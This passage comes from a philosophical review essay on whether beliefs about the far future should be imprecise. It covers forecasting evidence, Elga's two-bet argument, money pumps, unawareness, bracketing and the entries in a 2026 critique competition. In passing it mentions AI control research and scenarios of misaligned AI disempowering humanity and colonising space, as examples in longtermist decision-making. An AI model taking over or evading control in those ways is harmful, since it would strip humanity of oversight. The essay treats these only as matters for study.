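Carl Shulman, whom DiGiovanni quotes, rejects imprecise credences because "coarsening credences leads to worse decisions and predictions". The study supports him on predictions, at least for this kind of question. But rounding differs from suspending judgment, because a rounded forecast is still a single number, though a worse one. Someone whose credence is the interval from 0.60 to 0.64 hasn't rounded anything. The results do count against wide intervals. Eleven bins are each about nine percentage points wide, so a superforecaster would have trouble defending an interval of 0.4 to 0.7 on a typical tournament question.

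### From next year to the far future

People made the tournament forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how accurate forecasts are several years ahead. Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, had found in earlier work that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". He has written that nobody has shown that they can forecast anything beyond the very obvious in geopolitics or economics ten years ahead.

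Poor accuracy alone doesn't call for intervals. A forecaster with no special knowledge of a country can look up how often coups happen and give that figure to two decimals. No such base rate exists for the effects of a pause on the next million years. Lewis admits this but thinks ordinary forecasters also have to go beyond their base rates. In 2019, someone who knew the turnover rate of White House staff might have read that the chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, was at risk of losing his job. The turnover rate wouldn't have told them whether to raise a 10% forecast that he would be gone within the year to 11% or to 67%. Forecasters make such updates by judgment and still beat chance. Lewis therefore argues that forecasting the far future may "differ in degree, but not in kind" from ordinary forecasting.

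DiGiovanni replies that evidence that forecasts of next quarter's events can be precise to two decimal places doesn't show how precise our beliefs about the far future should be. That depends on how well forecasting skill transfers, and he thinks our view on this should itself be highly indeterminate. Decisions about the far future also depend on many variables, and moderate imprecision in each can add up. Suppose an action could do good through a chain of three steps and equal harm through another chain of three, and every step has a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Each chain then has a probability between 0.064 and 0.216. If the steps' probabilities can vary independently, the difference between the two chains' probabilities ranges from −0.152 to +0.152, so we can't say whether the good or the harm is more likely.

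In August 2026 Michael Dickens argued that no barrier separates the two cases. He took DiGiovanni's sentence that we have no direct evidence that superforecasters are calibrated about the far future, and replaced "the far future" with "2027". The sentence was still true, since nobody had yet scored forecasts about 2027, but hardly anyone would conclude that forecasters should suspend judgment about the next year. Dickens reasoned that if past success can support forecasts about a year unlike any before it, then we already accept evidence from imperfect analogies. The analogy to the far future is weaker, so it should support a weaker inference. He placed dice, geopolitics and the far future on one spectrum and saw no reason to treat any of them as a different kind of case.

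DiGiovanni replied that he doesn't claim a difference in kind, only that imprecision increases along the spectrum until any comparison of two actions becomes arbitrary. A gradual change can produce this result under maximality, because once a widening interval includes one half, neither action is preferred. So the absence of a barrier doesn't refute him. Dickens assumes that any evidence, however weak, is enough for a lean. That holds for someone who starts at exactly 0.5, but not for someone who starts with a wide interval, which is the case DiGiovanni cares about. Dickens chose not to discuss imprecise probabilities, so he gives no argument against starting with a wide interval.

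His challenge does mean, though, that DiGiovanni has to show more than that the far future is harder to predict. If the difference is one of degree, DiGiovanni needs reasons to think prediction is hard enough, and nobody has a way to measure that.

### Two bets and five dollars

Shulman's other claim was about decisions. The usual versions of it beg the question, but one argument doesn't. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes someone who cares only about money and learns in advance that they will be offered two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

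- **Bet A:** lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false.

Taking both brings in $5 whatever happens. If $p$ is the probability of H, then

$$EV_p(A) = 15 - 25p, \qquad EV_p(B) = 25p - 10.$$

Bet A is worth taking if $p$ is below 0.6, and Bet B if it is above 0.4. Every number satisfies at least one of these conditions, so nobody with a precise credence turns down both bets. For someone whose credence is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximality permits this person to refuse A and then refuse B, even though they know that taking both bets would guarantee them $5.

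Elga considers several ways out. One is to act on the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true must be worth exactly $45. That value is as suspiciously exact as the credence the interval was supposed to replace. Another is to let choices narrow beliefs, so that refusing A commits the person to thinking H likely, but by that rule, putting on a rain poncho should make someone more confident that it will rain.

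Elga later conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a person who always picks the option with the best worst-case expected value will take both bets if they think ahead. They can see that refusing A would lead them to refuse B too, while accepting A would lead them to accept B and guarantee the $5. But someone following this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. DiGiovanni also uses a different rule, maximality. Thinking ahead doesn't protect someone who follows it, since they may still refuse B after refusing A.

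Money pumps exploit the same weakness. Suppose a donor can't rank a pause project against a bednet project, and adding or removing $5 doesn't change that. They start with the pause project plus $5, swap both for the bednet project, and then swap that for the pause project without the $5. Maximality permits both swaps, but together they leave the donor $5 worse off. In 2022, Johan Gustafsson used money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

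DiGiovanni replies that the donor may make those swaps but doesn't have to, and can decline the second because of how they came to face it. Wlodek Rabinowicz's principle of "wise choice" allows people to take past choices into account in this way, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued against Elga that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions if we drop some of his stronger assumptions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, defends at least one imprecise model using a slightly weaker principle than his. Brian Hedden takes the more radical view that rationality concerns only what a person thinks and wants at one moment, so a loss spread over several moments doesn't show that the person was irrational.

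Elga uses a character called Sally to show a problem with looking back at earlier choices. Sally cares only about money and has a wide probability interval for rain. In one case, she has just refused Bet A and now considers Bet B. In the other, she considers Bet B without ever having been offered Bet A. Her beliefs about the rain and the payoffs available to her are the same in both cases. Yet if she has to look back, she may refuse Bet B in the second case but not in the first. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking one's plans implausible.

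That is odd, but it may be tolerable. As a plan, refusing both bets is worse than accepting both under every distribution in the set, so Sally has a reason not to refuse both that doesn't depend on superstition. People who find the oddity intolerable can side with Elga, as Grilo (2026) does in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* when dismissing DiGiovanni's argument about the far future.

Even then, Elga's argument requires only that the person with the interval bet as though they had some precise credence. It doesn't determine which one, and Elga says explicitly that the same evidence might permit several. At 0.2 they would take only Bet A and at 0.7 only Bet B, and either way they avoid the mistake of refusing both. But for someone deciding whether to work on a pause, the decision depends on which credence they use.

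### Learning by acting

A July 2026 essay, *The Learning Trap*, tried to settle the matter by simulation. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code for an entrant in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. At each of 500 steps in the main simulation, an agent chose either a safe option worth zero or one of ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. It then received noisy feedback on whatever it had tried. Over 300 runs, an agent with precise credences earned about 661 on average. An imprecise agent that acted only when a project looked good in the worst case never tried a project, so it learned nothing and earned zero. Another agent with the same imprecise credences picked at random among the permissible options and earned about 670.

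So the loss came from treating inaction as the default, which DiGiovanni has never recommended. When the simulation had no feedback and the evidence was symmetric, acting on a best guess did no better than flipping a coin.

The essay's more ambitious claim concerns exploration. An agent can stay in a familiar domain worth 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar domain is worth 2 per step with probability $p$, and otherwise causes a single loss of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar one. Over 10 steps, exploring has the higher expected value only if $p$ is above 0.84, but over 500 steps 0.09 is enough. If an agent's interval for $p$ is 0.15 to 0.9, the whole interval is above the 500-step threshold, so under maximality the agent should explore over that horizon, even without a best guess.

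DiGiovanni objected that nobody knows how many steps there will be. The threshold at 250 steps is 0.17, already inside the agent's interval, so an agent unsure whether it has 250 steps or 500 can't rank the two policies. He also thinks the model makes learning too easy, because one visit to the new domain reveals everything that matters there. People trying to improve the far future would have to discover every consideration that could reverse their verdict. The simulation still shows that someone with imprecise beliefs can have good reason to experiment when results come back soon.

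### Deferring to a better-informed self

Caspar Hare's 2010 argument doesn't involve any loss. Suppose you can't rank two prizes, and a coin toss decides which goes in the left box and which in the right. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Before you look, every distribution in your set favours the left box by exactly a dollar, so you should take it. But you also know that if you saw inside the boxes you would have no preference, because a dollar isn't enough to settle the comparison between the prizes. Your preference for the left box therefore conflicts with the plausible idea that we should defer to people who have all our evidence and more, since your better-informed self certainly wouldn't share it. DiGiovanni replies that this idea contains no information about the prizes, so it gives you no reason to rank one above the other. His reply doesn't resolve the conflict, and anyone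 with incomplete preferences still has to give up either the dollar or some of the deference.

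## What indeterminate beliefs imply for longtermist choice

### Choosing on other grounds

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni advises choosing for other reasons among the options that total consequences can't rule out. Besides moral duties, he mentions side constraints, which are limits on what people may do even for a good cause. He thinks these should count for more when people have no reason to expect an enormous benefit from their actions.

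Such reasons give longtermist projects little support. Someone can oppose factory farming because it is an atrocity happening now, but a duty to prevent atrocities doesn't favour a project aimed at the far future if the project could just as well make that future worse.

DiGiovanni also recommends thinking harder about what a good decision is. This might show that some interventions look good even under indeterminate beliefs, or that another rule gives more guidance than maximality. One candidate is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. He argues only that this reflection is more promising than arbitrary guesses, not that it has a high expected value.

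DiGiovanni is more doubtful about researching the facts. Someone undecided about an AI pause could study the parts of the question that research can answer and still be undecided because of the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of a pause is the sum of two parts. The first is between −10 and +10, and research could determine it exactly. The second is between −50 and +50, and research can't narrow it. Even if the first part turns out to be +10, the total could be anywhere from −40 to +60, so the researcher is still undecided. If the two ranges were swapped, any finding above +10 or below −10 would show whether a pause is good or bad. So the argument applies only to questions where the intractable part is large, and someone has to judge that in advance.

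Research also has a small chance of revealing a way to do enormous good. DiGiovanni answers that speculative harms can easily outweigh such an unlikely benefit. The findings might inspire people to push for a worse kind of pause, draw money away from better projects, or antagonise people at AI companies who would otherwise have supported alignment work.

### Does maximality permit too much?

If beliefs about the long run are severely indeterminate, maximality permits almost anything an impartial altruist might do, as in Mogensen's comparison of funding bednets with granting wishes. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and a 2020 paper by David Thorstad and Mogensen for the view that this result is absurd enough to discredit indeterminate beliefs.

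He replies that maximality gives sensible verdicts about ordinary goals. No plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into the road safer than staying on the pavement, so the rule forbids it to anyone who wants to avoid injury. If the rule gives little guidance to someone who values all consequences for everyone, he thinks the problem is probably that very ambitious goal.

The road example works because the walker has a narrow goal. For someone who cared only about total consequences, being hit by a car would have unforeseeable effects too, and maximality might permit the walk. DiGiovanni seems willing to accept this. He quotes Max Daniel, who thinks that "impartial goodness is freaking weird" and that people stay out of the road because they don't want to be hit, without needing any theory about long-term consequences.

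Chappell can still insist that some actions are obviously better from an impartial point of view, and that any argument to the contrary must be mistaken. DiGiovanni replies in his June 2026 summary that nobody can simply see which of two actions is impartially better, because that depends on their consequences, so confidence in the verdict has to come from confidence about the consequences. This is a good answer to someone who claims to know that bednets have better total effects, but it doesn't undermine the more ordinary conviction that buying them is the right thing to do.

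### How unawareness leads to cluelessness

DiGiovanni's June 2025 sequence on unawareness tries to show that beliefs about the far future should be indeterminate enough to matter for longtermist choice. Impartial altruists care about complete histories of the world, but people can imagine these only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni groups the possibilities that nobody has thought of into a "catch-all".

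In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni splits each coarse possibility into more specific versions and gives each version a value. For an AI takeover, one distribution might put 80% on the paperclips and 20% on the more generous AI, and another might reverse the weights. If the paperclip future were worth 0 and the other 10, the takeover would be worth 2 under the first distribution and 8 under the second. He keeps every plausible weighting and compares strategies using maximality.

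DiGiovanni's example is AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that working on it could lower the chance that AIs disempower humanity and then colonise space by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1. It might raise the chance by making AI companies complacent, for instance. So even if that future were certainly bad, we could not say whether the work makes it less likely. It is also unclear how bad that future would be compared with colonisation by humans, whose values vary a great deal. The work has positive expected value under some combinations of these estimates and negative expected value under others.

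DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, so they show only what follows if our estimates are that loose. He gives two reasons to think they are. First, dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help enough, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features considered, and people can keep track of only a few. Second, the considerations people have thought of are a biased sample. For example, people who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, while risk-averse people may notice more reasons against it.

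The 2026 summary sets out the argument as three premises about preferring A to B on impartial altruistic grounds:

- **Normative:** the preference is justified only if we in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb.
- **Conceptual:** if we understand the consequences coarsely enough, we have no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. We shouldn't then give the actions exact expected values, or force ourselves to guess which is better.
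- **Empirical:** largely because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions really is that coarse.

DiGiovanni concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

### Why unknown effects needn't cancel

A common reply, which DiGiovanni attributes to Soares and the philosopher William MacAskill, is that the effects nobody has thought of could go either way, so they cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks this confuses not knowing the direction of the effects with having equal reason to expect each direction. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds assumes that the unknown effects sum to zero, then realises that public sympathy for AIs could help misaligned ones take over. This is a reason to be more pessimistic about the effects still undiscovered, since there may be more like it. How much more pessimistic is unclear,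 but it would be a coincidence if the unknown effects still balanced exactly.

That doesn't show that the first assumption was wrong. Someone may stop thinking a coin is fair after a run of heads, but 1/2 can still have been the right credence before the first toss. The argument works better against people who have already made such discoveries, as longtermists have. They can't appeal to the symmetry of complete ignorance, so they need another reason to think that what they have learned leaves the unknown effects balanced.

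### Everyday choices and the train to Arbitraryland

People don't foresee every effect of eating a sandwich, but hardly anyone thinks they should suspend judgment about whether to eat one. DiGiovanni thinks such choices are justified because we understand what determines the results and have a long record of success in similar cases. He thinks we lack both when we try to improve the far future, where people keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions. Early warnings about dangerous AI, for example, looked clearly helpful, but they may have encouraged people to found companies that build it.

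The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people also use coarse models and overlook things in ordinary decisions. DiGiovanni agrees, but says this becomes a problem when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. As in his reply to Dickens about forecasting, he claims only that longtermist and ordinary decisions differ in degree.

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks where on that scale the line falls. In his short story, train passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but nobody knows where that happens. At the first station, they choose not to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction, which they are assumed to think bad. At the next, they can stop a superintelligent AI that is about to try to wipe out humanity. The attempt might fail and leave the survivors better prepared, much as small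 forest fires can prevent a large one, but this seems too unlikely to matter. That possibility matters more when the attacker is a group of bioengineers, and more again when it is a single head of state. Further along, the passengers only try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which might also make it more willing to retaliate against Russia.

The early stations show that the conclusion can't hold for every conceivable pair of actions. DiGiovanni has conceded this, allowing that people with far more evidence could compare some actions. A commenter pointed out that the button is an easy case because its description already includes its long-run effects. Buhler asks why the conclusion should cover every choice that people actually face. He doesn't offer a real choice that escapes the argument, but the empirical premise covers all real choices, and DiGiovanni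 supports it mainly with general considerations and one detailed example.

### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited critiques of the sequence. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered 7,000 dollars in ordinary prizes and up to 50,000 more for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to change the debate. The EA Forum published selected entries during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report 76 entries in *Results*. The judges gave 2,500 dollars to the philosopher Elliott Thornley and 1,500 each to the author Magnus Vinding and a writer using the name Impartial Partially.

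The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, withheld the large prize, which remains open, because the essays hadn't changed their minds significantly. All three know the subject well, but they had published arguments that the entrants were attacking, so their decision is only weak evidence that the critiques fail.

### Thornley: mixing options

Thornley accepted DiGiovanni's premises for the sake of argument and tried to show that the conclusion still doesn't follow. A simplified version of his example uses two distributions:

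| Option | Value under the first | Value under the second |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 100 | 0 |
| Bet against X | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin to choose a bet | 50 | 50 |
| Sure thing | 40 | 40 |

Neither bet beats the sure thing under both distributions, but the coin toss does. Maximality therefore ranks it above the sure thing, and the agent is justified in preferring one action to another after all. More generally, if the set of distributions includes all averages of its members and there are finitely many options, any option that isn't best under at least one distribution loses to some mixture of the others. Thornley concluded that people shouldn't choose such options, but may choose any option that is the single best under some distribution. Acting on a best guess usually meets that condition.

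Applying this requires identifying a real option that is never best. Thornley suggested giving $5 to Make-A-Wish. He proposed testing an option against its "flanking variants", here gifts of $4.99 and $5.01. He thought the $5 gift could be ruled out because no amount of reflection on present evidence would make it look better than both. A commenter replied that the three gifts might tie, in which case $5 could still be joint best. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. He instead asked whether reflection could ever make an option at least joint best among everything available, which he admitted is much harder to answer.

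Clifton liked the argument but doubted that being best under one distribution is a strong reason to choose an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He was reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views. He also questioned whether people must prefer the coin toss, because once the coin lands they hold one of the two bets, and they don't prefer either bet to the sure thing.

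### Vinding: preference by degree

Vinding objected to how abruptly maximality changes its verdict. If an action might prevent any amount of torture but might also add a nanosecond of it, the rule leaves the choice between acting and doing nothing completely open. A tiny piece of evidence that removes the nanosecond then produces a strict preference. He proposed that preferences should come in degrees. His illustrative formula, for cases where neither option wins under every distribution, is

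$$D(A,B) = \frac{m_A - m_B}{h_A + h_B},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of an option's range of expected values and $h$ is half the range's width. The grant worth between −20 and +40 has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 30. Compared with doing nothing, which is worth exactly 0, it scores 10/30, or 1/3. The weak evidence that left maximality's verdict unchanged in the earlier example would raise this to nearly a half.

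Mogensen found it hard to say what such a degree means, because maximality only determines whether or not to prefer A. Clifton worried mainly that the edges of the ranges are too vague to yield even a degree. If the grant's lowest value were −40, its score would be zero. DiGiovanni likewise saw no reason to think that, for choices about the far future, the upper end lies further from zero than the lower.

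Clifton also disliked the fact that adding the same background prospect to both options can reverse the ranking. Vinding gave an example with four distributions:

| Prospect | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

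Under each distribution, the difference between A and B is the same with or without the background, yet A ranks higher without it and B ranks higher with it. Vinding thought this reversal might be acceptable if the range of total outcomes matters, and he wasn't committed to the midpoint formula. But it is awkward for longtermists, because their choices always come with a vast background they can't affect.

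### Impartial Partially: asking each person

Bracketing sets aside the consequences one is clueless about and decides by the rest. DiGiovanni had worried that people could divide up the consequences however they liked. A donor might keep the lives that bednets save and set aside everything else, or might keep one possible future full of happy people that the donation makes less likely. In 2025 he, Clifton and two co-authors proposed dividing them by person, among other ways, and described two procedures. Bottom-up bracketing asks which option is better for each person, ignores those for whom this is unclear, and adds up the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare gives a clear answer. They rejected the bottom-up version because of cases like this one, where nobody has any idea how likely the event E is:

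| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if E happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if E happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first person is better off with A whatever happens. A is better in expectation for the second person only if E has a probability above 2/3, and for the third only if it is below 1/3, so it is undecided which option is better for either of them. Bottom-up bracketing therefore favors A, although B produces more total welfare in every case.

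*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defended that choice, arguing that if altruistic reasons come from individual people, only the first person has a complaint, and it is against B. Mogensen objected that we could invent the name Twiggy for whoever would get 20 under B, and A is certainly worse for Twiggy. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* moved DiGiovanni towards the bottom-up version, though he thought moments of a person's life might be a better unit than whole persons.

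The judges' greater doubt was whether the method gives any guidance in practice. Because small delays change who is born, as in Greaves's example of the old lady, most people in the far future will exist only if we choose one option rather than the other. Clifton pointed out that if not existing counts as zero welfare, everyone who would be happy under either option counts in favour of that option, and the total is as unclear as before. Impartial Partially replied that people who never exist have no welfare level, but accepted that anyone who would exist and suffer gives us a reason against creating them. The strength of that reason is indeterminate, so some choices stay open. The essay does not address whether these include the choices we now face.

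### What each answer would change

DiGiovanni thinks that which premise someone rejects should affect what they work on. People who reject the normative premise because they accept bracketing should arguably favour near-term causes, such as bednets, whose clearest benefits go to people alive now. That holds only if bracketing leaves the unborn out of the calculation, which Clifton doubts.

Those who accept the normative premise but think we should always form a best guess have to guess about everything, including other civilisations, and can't ignore considerations just because they sound far-fetched. Several writers have argued that reducing the risk of human extinction is still the better choice after weighing all this, but DiGiovanni wants the case made much more carefully.

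Others may accept both premises but think the empirical premise doesn't hold for a few cautious strategies, such as saving money or doing research until the situation is clearer. They should then choose those strategies over popular projects that depend on arbitrary guesses. Vinding also favours research and building up flexible resources, because future altruists could use them for whatever they learn is best. DiGiovanni isn't persuaded even of this, since a donor who saves may lead others to save money that an urgent and valuable project needed. Someone who accepts all three premises gets no guidance from impartial altruism, but can still be honest and compassionate and act against present cruelty.
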